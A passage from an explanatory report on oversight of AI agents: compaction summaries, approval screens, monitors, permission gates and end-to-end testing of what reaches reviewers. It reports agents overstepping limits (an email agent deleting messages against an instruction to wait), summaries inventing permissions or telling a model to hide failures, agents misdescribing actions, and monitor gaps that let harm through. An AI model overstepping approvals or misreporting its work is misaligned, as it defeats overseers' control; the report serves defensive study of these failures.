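The reduction in time was medium-sized (Hedges' g of −0.65, where 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large), but its confidence interval includes zero. The rise in misplaced confidence was large (g of 0.85), though its interval only just excludes zero. The change in accuracy was too small to mean much.

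The averages also imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct judgements came from recognising right answers, so the new display did not help participants catch any more errors. The confidence result rests on only those 11 judgements per display.

The false confidence may be explained by the annotations, which followed the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display gave it a green tick. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand, but this approach imitates a system that builds its summary from the agent's narration. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may have contributed to the problem. Ticks based on an independent check might have a different effect, but the study did not test them.

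Participants in the second study also asked for summaries to include what the agent looked for and failed to find, which most summaries leave out. For example, a summary that gives a child's ticket price looks complete even if the agent estimated the price. Adding "estimated, because no child price was found" shows the reader where to look.

### When the agent's own summary loses an instruction

Agents also write summaries for themselves. A model can hold only a limited amount of text, so when a session grows too long, the software replaces most of the history with a summary and the agent continues from that. Developers call this compaction. A person may never read the summary, but it can determine what the agent does next.

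An incident on 23 February 2026 shows the risk. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction included the words "don't action until I tell you to", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger, and the agent began deleting messages. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it kept going until she ran to the computer.

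Yue says the agent lost the instruction to wait when it compressed the session. That is plausible, but it is her own explanation of what happened inside the agent. When she later asked whether it remembered the instruction, the agent replied that it did and had violated it. This reply is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just repeated the instruction.

Here the agent lost the information. No reviewer approved the deletions on the basis of a poor summary, and nothing suggests that a log or screen hid them. A permission gate that held every deletion would have stopped the agent, whatever it had forgotten.

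Compaction can add permissions as well as lose restrictions. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gave small open-weight models artificial office and coding tasks, each with an exact list of what it allowed. The software compacted each session partway through, and Chu checked whether the summary matched the list. On new tasks, 1.2% of summaries from Qwen3-8B contained an invented restriction and 0.1% contained a false permission. For gpt-oss-20b, the rates were 2.4% and 1.3%. The true rates could be higher, because readers examined only summaries that a simple program had flagged.

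In one case, a manager called Ben Mehta approved a change and then withdrew his approval, but the summary recorded that he had approved it with a condition. To test whether such errors matter, Chu restarted sessions from the moment of compaction, once with the false permission and once with neutral filler instead. With the filler, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. However, Chu decided to pool those runs only after seeing the data, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in 48. The evidence on invented restrictions is weaker still. Chu's pre-planned test showed no clear effect on how often the agent asked for confirmation.

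Larger models have related problems. Chu cites OpenAI's report that, during training, 2.15% of one model's compaction summaries and 0.27% of another's contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI said that better grading reduced the rate in later training.

This matters to a reviewer if the compacted summary replaces the original conversation in the transcript. The reviewer could then mistake a false "Ben Mehta approved" for real consent, and consent is what Anthropic's classifier most often misjudged. The safer design keeps the user's instructions and approvals word for word, outside the summary, and gives them to both the agent and the reviewer. It should also remove the summary's own statements about permission, because when Chu left a planted false approval in place and added the true permissions after it, the correction only partly worked.

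Rewording the agents' standing instructions also helped. They had included the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." Replacing it with one that explained where requirements come from reduced the share of summaries containing invented restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks. The agents still asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before.

### How to check a summary

The checker lists the facts that the summary must contain by reading the log before the summary. Reading the summary first would make it easy to overlook whatever its author overlooked. Minimal pairs supply most of the facts, but the list should also include refused actions, required steps that the agent skipped, and limits that the user set.

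The checker then looks for each required fact in the summary and checks whether the log supports each statement in the summary. Suppose a user asked an agent to remove unused accounts from a test database and run the tests. The summary has three statements: that the agent removed 40 accounts, that all tests pass, and that it updated the documentation, which it did.

| Required fact, from the log | In the summary? |
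|---|---|
| The agent deleted 40 accounts | Yes |
| The accounts were in the live database | Missing |
| The agent made no backup | Missing |
| The agent ran no tests | Contradicted by "all tests pass" |
| The proxy refused an upload to an outside address | Missing |

Three of the five required facts are missing, and one of the three statements is false. The two counts need to stay separate. If the agent had left out the sentence about tests, every statement in the summary would be true, and a checker who looked only for errors would pass it, even though the reviewer would not know that the agent had deleted live accounts. A single "quality" score could also hide this omission if the summary included several correct but unimportant statements.

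Missing facts and false statements also need different repairs. When a fact is missing, the checker finds out whether the summary's author ever had it. If the log given to the author didn't name the database, for example, better instructions won't help, and the operator has to add the name to the log before the author receives it. If the author had the fact and dropped it, a program can copy it from the log into a fixed place in every summary. For false statements, the software can require each statement to link to a supporting event and mark any that doesn't.

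A model can do much of the comparing, but someone should check its verdicts against a sample judged by hand. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did this with their 99 claims, the model agreed with the human on only 56%. It usually erred in the agent's favour, accepting 37 claims the human rejected and rejecting 7 the human accepted. They therefore drew no conclusions from the model's estimate of how often reports were false. The AI readers in Chu's study were also more lenient than the two human readers. An operator who relies on an unchecked model will probably underestimate the error rate.

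Serious errors are also rare, so a small sample can miss them. If 2% of summaries contain one, a checker who reads 20 has about a two-thirds chance of finding none. The checker would have to read about 150 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

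## Showing the action on the approval screen

An approval screen can leave out what a reviewer needs even when the record behind it is complete. OpenShell had this fault until May 2026. When an agent proposed a network rule, the gateway stored the whole rule, including its protocol, access level, methods, and paths. But `openshell rule get`, the command developers used to review proposals, printed only the host and port.

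zredlined fixed the command in OpenShell's pull request 1151, which the project merged on 9 May. The table shows how three rules for GitHub would look before and after the fix.

| What the rule permits | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any request to the host | `api.github.com:443` | `api.github.com:443 [L4]` |
| Reading only | `api.github.com:443` | `api.github.com:443 [L7 rest, access=read-only]` |
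| Writing one file | `api.github.com:443` | `api.github.com:443 [L7 rest, allow PUT <path of that file>]` |

The last row is the rule Codex proposed for its Markdown file, without the long path, which the real display prints in full. zredlined calls the fix a "pure display change" because it changed neither the stored rules nor how they are enforced.

The fix changed only the endpoint line, so developers could presumably already see the proposal's other lines, which gave the program's name and the agent's rationale. On the old screen, only Codex's claim that curl would write just one file indicated that the rule was narrow. A rule for the whole host with the same rationale would have looked the same.

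The new display still takes knowledge and care to read correctly. `[L4]` means any method and any path, but a reader has to know the networking term to understand that. None of the three forms shows whether the proxy will enforce the rule or only audit it, so a developer has to check that setting separately. Paths can also contain wildcards. NVIDIA's sample proposal allows PUT requests to `/repos/NVIDIA/OpenShell/contents/docs/**`, where the two asterisks stand for everything under the docs folder. A reviewer who reads the line quickly could mistake it for a single file.

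### How messages become generic

The faulty line came from a function that used one template for every endpoint, so it could include only what all endpoints had in common. It printed the host and port, which connection-level and request-level rules both have, and dropped everything that distinguished the two kinds of rule.

OpenShell's log has a similar weakness. In a run that zredlined published on 28 May, the message "Policy reloaded successfully" appears three times. The first reload came before the agent had proposed anything. The second let curl read a public file, and the third let it write to GitHub with the user's credentials. The three lines differ only in the time and a 64-character hash. The log's lines for the proposals are much better, since each gives the program, host, method and path. A developer could find out what the third reload had changed from a line six seconds earlier,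 but would have to match the two by time.

Fallback text is another source of vague messages. The display software shows it when an event has a missing field or a type the software doesn't recognise. Programmers tend to choose a phrase that can't be wrong, such as "The agent wants to use a tool". That is true of every request, so it doesn't help reviewers decide which ones to approve. Fallback text is also most likely to appear for new or unusual actions, which reviewers know least about.

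Severity labels can make a message look more informative than it is. OpenShell logs the refused PUT as medium severity. When the proxy allows the same PUT a few seconds later, OpenShell logs it as informational, as it does the policy reload that permitted it. The label reflects whether the proxy stopped the request, not how much harm the request could do. Someone who filters the log for medium severity and above would see only the refused write.

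An early version of zredlined's May draft graded proposed rules by severity, but zredlined later removed the grades. OpenShell's design proposal for the feature argues that severity depends on context that a rule-checking program doesn't have. For example, a write to GitHub may be routine in a release process but suspicious in a task that only analyses data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends marking an action green if it is easy to undo, yellow if it is difficult and red if it is impossible. This is easier to defend than a general risk score because software can often check whether an action can be undone, for example by looking for a backup. The screen should still give the reason beside the colour.

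A prompt can also be exact and still tell the reviewer very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) sorted 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found 31 involving uninformative approval prompts, which showed a command instead of its effects on the user's files. One example is `python3 setup.py`, which hides the script's contents just as `bash setup.sh` does. In a talk at a conference of the software-security organisation OWASP, Vajha (2026) described related faults, including screens that omit a tool's arguments or the source of its data and screens that summarise the agent's intent without showing the impact.

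### One template for each kind of decision

The alternative is to write a separate template for each kind of decision, with the fields that distinguish the minimal pairs. The examples below illustrate this for the actions discussed earlier.

| Decision | Text on the screen |
|---|---|
| Request-level rule | Let curl create or replace notes/today.md in acme/site on GitHub, as often as it likes, until someone destroys the sandbox |
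| Connection-level rule | Let curl send any request, including deletions, to api.github.com until someone destroys the sandbox |
| File deletion | Delete /srv/customers (1,204 files). No backup found |
| Git push | Send 3 commits to github.com/acme/site, which is public |
| Payment | Pay €400 to Acme Supplies, account ending 4471. The account on file ends 9020 |

The second row shows in words that there is no restriction. OpenShell's old display, by contrast, left out the restrictions on a narrow rule, so the rule looked broad. A developer who saw this often enough might have started to read broad rules as narrow. If a rule has no limit on method or path, the template should print "any".

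A required field with no value should appear as "unknown", as in the earlier example of the missing path. The software should not switch to a vaguer template that doesn't need the field, because the reviewer would have no sign that anything was missing. For an action with no template, the safest fallback is to show the raw record, state that the software cannot explain it, and hold the action.

Putting technical terms into plain words can make a description wrong. GitHub uses PUT to create or replace a file, but also to merge a pull request, so a template that translated every PUT as "create or replace" would describe the merge wrongly. The template has to use both the method and the path, and the exact request should appear below the plain sentence.

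Someone also has to maintain the templates, because each new tool needs at least one and a tool's developer can change what its arguments mean. A team could make this manageable by refusing to enable a tool until it has a template, and by having a program render both events in every minimal pair and report any pair that comes out identical. zredlined's fix included a small version of this check, a test that covers all three forms of the endpoint line.

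### What practitioners look for

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* about how they handle agents' permission requests, then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% of those 107 said they read requests carefully, and 34% said they skim them. Some look at particular parts, with 32% checking which file the request names and 25% focusing on the command or title. Designers should therefore be careful about what goes in the title, because it is most of what some reviewers read.

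Practitioners also try to judge whether a request fits the task. Two-thirds said they were less likely to grant one that didn't, and 64% looked more closely at requests they hadn't expected. To judge fit, they have to compare the action with the user's instruction, so the screen should show both. A reviewer who can't see the instruction has to remember it, which is harder if they wrote it an hour ago or are supervising several agents.

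When Salerno and colleagues asked what people wanted to change, the answers were fairly specific:

- 57.9% wanted lasting records or audit logs;
- 56.1% wanted finer controls over permissions or resources;
- 47.7% wanted more transparency about the agent's activity;
- 45.8% wanted to see which resources the agent had accessed.

The respondents chose from a list that the researchers had built from the interviews, and their answers show what they believe they do and want, not how they behave. Nearly half wanted more transparency, but 42% said they sometimes cut short or skipped reading the agent's reasoning because they were short of time, tired or faced with too much information. Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools should make the important parts easier to find instead of just showing more.

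The wish for finer controls fits the findings of *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), which tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that gave them little insight or control. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, users had to approve each action covered by a permission policy separately, and the researchers found no way to grant approval in advance.

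Salerno and colleagues also suggest that prompts should show whether an action can be undone and how. Their interviewees treated deleting something they could restore very differently from making a permanent change to the system, although a permission system may put both in the same category.

The refusal button can be as generic as the text above it. One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that a user who chooses "deny" may object to the agent reading one password file, or to any action that depends on having the password. The screen should let the user specify which.

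Existing tools offer reviewers different choices. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends "approve", "reject" and "modify", where "modify" lets the reviewer edit the action's parameters first. Inspect, a program for testing AI models, offers "approve", "reject" and "terminate" by default. According to UK AISI's *Tool Approval*, it can't offer "modify" because the operator has no way to enter the changed call. OpenShell's written reasons for a rejection come closest to what Salerno and colleagues describe, because a developer can use them to rule out a whole approach. The agent may not comply, though, because the proxy enforces only the rules.

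### Showing the observed action

A template is only as reliable as the information that fills it. An agent that writes its own approval prompt can misdescribe the action, either by mistake or because an attacker has gained control of it. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, gives the name "consent integrity" to the property that such prompts lack, and sets four conditions for it:

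1. A trusted program builds the display from the action it observes, not from the agent's narration.
2. The display includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go, whether the action runs downloaded code, and whether it reads credentials, gains privileges, writes outside the workspace or destroys something for good.
3. The reviewer sees the request and answers it through a channel that the agent cannot write to or answer itself.
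4. The approval covers that exact action and no other.

The idea comes from digital signatures, where the text on the screen must match the text the person signs. Some devices for storing cryptocurrency have their own small screen so that a compromised computer can't change the payment details the owner sees.

Agents make the second condition harder to meet. Most people understand a payment's amount and recipient, but an agent's action may reach the trusted program as a long shell command, and no program can work out in advance what every command will do. Weng therefore settles for a weaker guarantee. If the program can't classify an action, the screen marks it as "uninspectable" instead of presenting it as safe. The aim is to prevent "silent approval bypasses", in which a harmful action runs although the screen neither identified the danger nor marked the action as uninspectable.

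Weng built part of this system in about 500 lines of Python. The prototype analyses commands, produces the display and ties each approval to its action. It also reads scripts before they run and tracks which files came from the internet. Weng assumed but did not build the protected channel to the reviewer and a sandbox that forces every action through the program.

The main tests used two public catalogues of commands. Weng derived 1,330 commands from GTFOBins, which lists ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, and tldr-pages provided 28,798 examples of normal use.

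| Outcome | Misuse commands | Ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Marked uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Prompted because of a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Passed without a prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The 10.0% is the share of misuse that would have run without anyone being asked. All 133 of these commands used programs on the prototype's list of trusted tools. The prototype also marked most ordinary commands as uninspectable simply because their programs weren't on the list. A longer list would reduce the prompts but let more misuse through. Weng found no way to avoid this trade-off for a program that looks only at the command, and suggests that avoiding it would require watching what the command does as it runs.

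The table also shows that "uninspectable" was more common among ordinary commands than among misuse. The label was accurate in these tests, but it didn't help identify the dangerous commands, which makes it another generic message. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users already accept 93% of permission prompts, and a warning on nearly every command would give them little reason to stop at any particular one.

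The rates in real use could be different. The ordinary commands came from 6,503 tools, many of them obscure, and each example counted once. An agent that mostly runs git, Python and a few file utilities would match the trusted list far more often. The test still gives a fair picture of which way the errors go, because Weng wrote neither catalogue. An earlier version of the prototype had no silent passes on Weng's own examples, even though it let common kinds of misuse through.

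Weng leaves open whether people would understand an accurate display. Consent integrity guarantees that the screen matches the action, but a reviewer can still misread the screen.

### Binding the approval to the action

To meet the fourth condition, Weng's prototype computes a hash of the exact action when the reviewer approves it, and refuses to run anything with a different hash under that approval. It stopped all three substitutions that Weng tried. Weng treats this as a demonstration that the code works, not as a finding. The hash check would fail if the agent could act without going through the program.

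A hash suits an approval that covers one action. OpenShell's approvals cover rules, and the reviewer's command identifies a rule by the ID of its proposal. A few days after the project merged pull request 1151, zredlined found that if an agent sent a second proposal for the same host, port and program, the gateway silently combined it with the existing entry but gave the agent a new ID that the gateway never stored. When a reviewer tried to reject the proposal by that ID, the command failed with "chunk not found" ("chunk" is OpenShell's word for a proposed rule).

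This would have been most common, and mattered most, after a reviewer rejected a broad rule and the agent sent a narrower one for the same host, port and program. The fix gives every agent-written proposal its own entry and ID. The automatic drafter still groups its proposals, as intended, but now returns the ID of the existing entry.

The approval must also match what the proxy actually enforces. According to NVIDIA's documentation, OpenShell tells the waiting agent to retry only after the sandbox's policy covers the approved rule. This confirms that the approved access is in place but doesn't rule out extra access, since a broader policy would also cover the rule.

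### An independent statement of what a rule grants

A reviewer can read a proposed rule correctly and still misjudge its effect, because the rule combines with those already in force. The rule checker mentioned earlier, which OpenShell's design proposal calls the policy prover, deals with this by comparing the sandbox's permissions before and after the change and reporting only what is new. For example, it might print `capability_expansion: PUT on api.github.com:443 via /usr/bin/curl`, which means curl could already reach GitHub with credentials and would now also be able to write. The agent can explain why it wants the access, but it can't edit this line.

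The run that zredlined published on 28 May shows why a second account is worth having. The approval request for the GitHub write had these lines, with the long paths shortened here:

| Line | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | curl | The proposed rule |
| Reason | Let curl create or update one file in the demo repository | The agent |
| Finding | New access with credentials to api.github.com, via curl | The prover |
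| Finding | New access with credentials to api.github.com, via Codex | The prover |
| Access | PUT to one file's path on api.github.com | The proposed rule |

In the second finding, the prover reports that the rule would give the Codex program itself access to GitHub with credentials. Codex appears nowhere else in the request, and the agent's reason and the "Binary" line mention only curl. zredlined doesn't comment on this. It may well be harmless, since Codex had launched curl, but a reviewer who wanted to limit access to one program would need to know about it. The two lines are labeled "1 new finding", probably because the prover counts categories of finding rather than programs.

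Another gap in the prover's categories is that they cover new hosts and new methods but not new paths. Suppose a reviewer has approved the PUT request for the Markdown file, and the agent then proposes a rule for PUT requests to a workflow file that GitHub runs automatically. By zredlined's definitions, curl would gain neither a new host nor a new method, so the prover would report nothing. With automatic approval switched on, the rule would take effect without a person seeing it. These two requests are the second pair in the earlier table of minimal pairs, and they differ in their path.

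The prover also checks whether a credential exists but not what it permits, so it would report new write access for curl even if the user's GitHub token could only read. This error is less serious because it causes an unnecessary prompt rather than a missed one. zredlined's change was still a draft at the end of May and listed finer handling of credentials as later work.

### Four screens and 960 decisions

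In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether better approval screens lead to better decisions. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media. Each approved or refused 12 requests from an agent, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

Many of these violations were not visible in the request itself. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the company's outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is ordinary. To see the problem, a reviewer needs to know that the file contains raw invoice rows and that the user said to send only the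 totals.

Each volunteer used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen:

- a conventional prompt, with a short description of the action;
- the exact arguments of the tool call as well;
- a chronological log, which adds the user's instructions and a list of everything the agent had done;
- a "ledger", which has the same facts as the log in a different arrangement.

The ledger quotes the user's instructions at the top and shows the exact pending action beside the history of the files involved. It describes the combined effect just above the buttons, with links to the supporting log entries. In this case, the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The ledger never states that the action breaks the instructions, because that would have given its users a fact that the log's users lacked.

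| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s | 57.1% |
| Exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s | 67.9% |
| Chronological log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s | 76.7% |
| Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s | 81.7% |

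Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals fell from 66 with the conventional prompt to 39 with the log. Hossain and colleagues report no interval for that difference, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the median decision took more than twice as long because of the extra facts.

People using the log still approved 39 of the unsafe requests, almost a third. They could see the user's instructions and the full history, so they missed a danger that the screen showed. Many of the 66 approvals with the conventional prompt happened because the prompt didn't show the danger. For example, someone who saw only that the agent wanted to send report.csv to an approved auditor could not have known about the invoice rows.

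Only the step from the log to the ledger keeps the facts the same, so it is the only test of how the screen is arranged. The evidence for this step is much weaker.

| Ledger compared with log | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | −7.9 points | −19.7 to 3.8 |
| Legitimate requests approved | −1.7 points | −10.9 to 7.5 |
| Comprehension | +5.1 points | −4.1 to 14.8 |
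| Median time | −5.4 seconds | −11.0 to −0.1 |

The first interval is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or a small harm. Only the interval for time excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had found that a faster display could make people more confident in their mistakes. The ledger's users showed no sign of this. Their confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than the log users' did, though this difference may also be due to chance.

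The ledger seemed to help least in the most complicated cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several steps. In these cases, users of each screen approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a file that passed through several others, and that a diagram or a step-by-step account might work better. With only 30 decisions per screen, the finding is preliminary and needs testing in another study.

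The effect on legitimate requests matters more in ordinary use than in the study, where half the requests were violations, because real violations are much rarer. If 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, the log's users would approve about three of the 10 unsafe requests and refuse about 124 legitimate ones. The ledger's users would approve between two and three unsafe requests and refuse about 140 legitimate ones. The ledger would therefore prevent slightly less than one unsafe approval but cause about 17 more needless refusals. That is worthwhile if one mistake could leak a company's accounts, but not if it would only mean restoring a file. These numbers are only a guide, because people who rarely see a violation would probably also approve more of everything. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory.

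### When the monitor lacks part of the record

In the study, the researchers made sure that the ledger's statements were correct, but in real use, software would have to produce them. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor to do this and tested it separately. It records the arguments and effects of each tool call and ignores the agent's own account. It also tracks which files the agent used to make each new file, and assumes that the new file may contain anything from them. Before an important action, it compares the likely effect with the user's instructions and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

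The test had 120 points at which an agent was about to break its instructions. The monitor raised an alert at 107 of them (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" at six. At another 120 points, where the action was legitimate, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice. The points were scripted variations on 24 scenarios, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

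The researchers also used the monitor as a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns without asking anyone. They tried it with two small open models acting as the agent.

| Agent | Unsafe actions carried out, gate off | Gate on | Legitimate tasks completed, gate off | Gate on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 of 120 | 6 of 120 | 104 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58 of 120 | 7 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

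This reduction is far larger than any of the screens achieved, but the two experiments used different cases, so their results can't be compared directly. Hossain and colleagues conclude that the gate should handle whatever software can decide, and that people are most useful where the monitor is unsure.

To find out which information the monitor depended on, the researchers removed one part at a time. They ran this test on the 80 harder violations, which no single request would reveal.

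| What the monitor had | Violations detected, of 80 |
|---|---|
| Everything | 69 (86.2%) |
| No links between files | 48 (60.0%) |
| No comparison with the user's instructions | 30 (37.5%) |
| No running history | 16 (20.0%) |
| Only part of the telemetry | 51 (63.8%) |

Without the user's instructions, the monitor also raised 15 false alerts instead of five. It could still recognise sensitive actions in general, but not the ones this user had ruled out. This supports putting the user's instructions in the record, which a network proxy or a kernel rule cannot do alone.

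The last row of the table is the closest to the losses described in earlier sections. Telemetry means the records that the monitor receives, and an overloaded queue or a badly written parser could also remove some of them. With some records missing, the monitor detected 18 fewer violations. Yet the number of unsafe actions that got through the gate rose only from six to eight, because the monitor often detected that its history was incomplete and the gate blocked those cases. The agent also completed fewer of its permitted tasks, 76.7% compared with 83.3% when the records were complete.

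An operator could send the unknown cases to a person instead of blocking them, as Hossain and colleagues suggest, and state on the screen what evidence is missing. The reviewer would then lack the same evidence the monitor needed to reach a decision. To decide any better than the monitor, they would need another source for that evidence, such as the file itself, and enough time to check it before answering.

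## Testing the path from action to decision

Some losses appear only when the stages run together, so an operator can check each stage separately and still not know what reaches the reviewer. It is more reliable to send known actions through the whole path and compare what comes out with what went in. The table lists five tests, cheapest first. The order matters because measuring how carefully people read a screen is of little use if the screen omits the danger.

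| Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Send tracer events and count arrivals | Every tracer reaches the screen once, in time for the decision |
| Compare each required field at the enforcement point and on the screen | Every field matches, or the screen marks it as missing |
| Show reviewers the minimal pairs | Reviewers who see one event at a time give both the right decision |
| Repeat with other lengths, character sets, loads and software versions | The screen marks every loss that appears |
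| Mix seeded cases into reviewers' ordinary work | Reviewers refuse enough of the dangerous cases and approve enough of the safe ones, by limits the operator set beforehand |

### Counting tracer events

A tracer event is a harmless test action with known contents. In OpenShell, for example, a tester could use curl to try to write files to a scratch repository from inside a real sandbox whose policy forbids it. Each file name includes a serial number, such as `tracer-0147.md`, that the tester can look for later. The test starts inside the sandbox because test lines written straight into the log, though easier to produce, would bypass the proxy and the supervisor and couldn't reveal any losses there.

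The tester then looks for each number in the supervisor's log, the gateway, the outside collector and the reviewer's screen. If number 147 is in the supervisor's log but not at the gateway, the fault lies between them. Allowed actions need their own tracers because OpenShell handles them differently from refusals. Its automatic drafter groups similar refusals, so 300 refused tracers could reach the reviewer as a single proposed rule. The tester should decide in advance whether that counts as 300 arrivals or one.

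Suppose all 300 arrive. The true loss rate could still be above zero, because a rare fault may not have occurred during the test. If each tracer has a chance p of disappearing, independently of the others, the chance that all 300 arrive is (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when p is just under 1%:

(1 − 0.00994)^300 ≈ 0.05

If all 300 tracers arrive, the tester can be 95% confident that the loss rate is no higher than about 1%. When no tracers are lost, dividing 3 by the number sent gives nearly the same bound, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 tracers. If one of the 300 is lost, the bound is about 1.6%.

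The bound applies only to the kinds of event tested, so 300 refused GitHub writes provide no evidence about git pushes or payments. The bound also assumes that the tracers are independent. If the tester sends all 300 in one quiet minute, they probably all enter the same half-empty queue, and the result is closer to one observation than to 300. Spreading them over several days and sandboxes makes them more independent.

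### Comparing fields and pairs

An event can arrive incomplete, so the tester compares each required field's value at the enforcement point with its value on the screen. A field fails if its value has changed or if it is missing and not marked as missing. This test would have caught the error in zredlined's May run, where the agent's command used https but the log line recorded http.

The tester has to check what appears on the screen, for example in a screenshot. Zed's test for long commands passed because it checked the text before the display code hid the last line.

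Small losses at each stage can become large ones by the end. If five stages each keep a field 98% of the time, and the losses are independent, the field survives the whole path

0.98^5 ≈ 0.90

or about 90% of the time. If the stages all dropped the same records, perhaps because those records were too long, 98% would survive. If no two stages ever dropped the same record, exactly 90% would. Each team might reasonably regard its own 2% as acceptable, and nobody would notice the 10% without testing the whole path. Decisions that need several fields fare worse. If three fields each survive 90% of the time, independently, all three reach the reviewer only 73% of the time.

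A program can quickly check whether the two screens in a minimal pair are identical, but it will pass some pairs that a person can't tell apart. For example, it would pass OpenShell's three "Policy reloaded successfully" lines because their times and hashes differ. The tester therefore needs human reviewers, who should see one event at a time, with other cases in between, because someone reviewing a real request doesn't have the harmless version to compare it with. A reviewer who guesses has a one in four chance of getting both events right, so each pair needs several reviewers.

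### Varying the conditions

A path that handles short English commands on a quiet day may fail under other conditions. To test length, the tester uses commands just below, at and just above each known limit, with the decisive words at the start, middle or end. To test character sets, the tester includes Chinese text, which reaches a byte limit in fewer characters than English text; letters from other alphabets that look like English ones; and control characters that display text in a different order from the one the computer reads.

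Cuts of this kind happen the same way every time, so one tracer per combination is enough. Five lengths, three positions, four character sets and two software versions make 120 tracers, which a program can send in a few minutes. Losses under load are partly random, so testing for them takes the full 300 tracers at each load level. At least one level should overfill the supervisor's 1,024-line queue to show what happens when it overflows.

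The tester should save the whole set and rerun it after every update. When schemas change as often as Docker's, this only works if the reruns are automatic.

### Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers

Once the path passes, the operator can test the reviewers with seeded cases, which are requests with known right answers that appear among ordinary ones. The software must prevent dangerous seeded cases from running, whatever the reviewer decides. It should also save an image of the screen at each decision, so that if a reviewer approves a dangerous case, the operator can check whether the danger was visible. The set needs safe cases too, because otherwise a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score.

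Anthropic ran a large trial of this kind before making auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer.

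The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, and the auto mode classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out how many commands were stopped by both, by only one, or by neither.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command, and either could have blocked it, the catch rate would have been 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

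Testers also did worse in longer sessions, with refusals falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but people who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked through prompts faster from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random.

The danger was visible in the text of the prompt, so a tester who approved it had missed it. The trial measures attention and judgement, but it can't show how often real prompts leave out information the user needs.

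Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results to explain why most users would no longer see these prompts. Anthropic didn't list the dangerous commands or report how often the testers and the classifier blocked safe ones. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than developers at work. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for any of these problems to explain easily.

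The developer Simon Willison wrote the next day that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims. As an example of an attack that might get through, Willison described a software package with instructions to run `uvx fetch-model-files .` before its tests. The command looks like routine setup, but the program it downloads could steal data. Neither a person nor a classifier could see that from the command alone, and the trial left out cases with this kind of missing information.

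In Anthropic's data from real work, users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, compared with the 93% the company reported in March. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of requests were bad, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they read some things closely. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, so many actions involve no human decision to test.

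Anthropic also had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

### How the two failures multiply

A reviewer stops a dangerous action only if the decisive detail arrives and the reviewer acts on it. If the detail arrives 90% of the time, as in the five-stage example, and the reviewer refuses 13.6% of the dangers on the screen, the share stopped is

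0.90 × 0.136 ≈ 0.12

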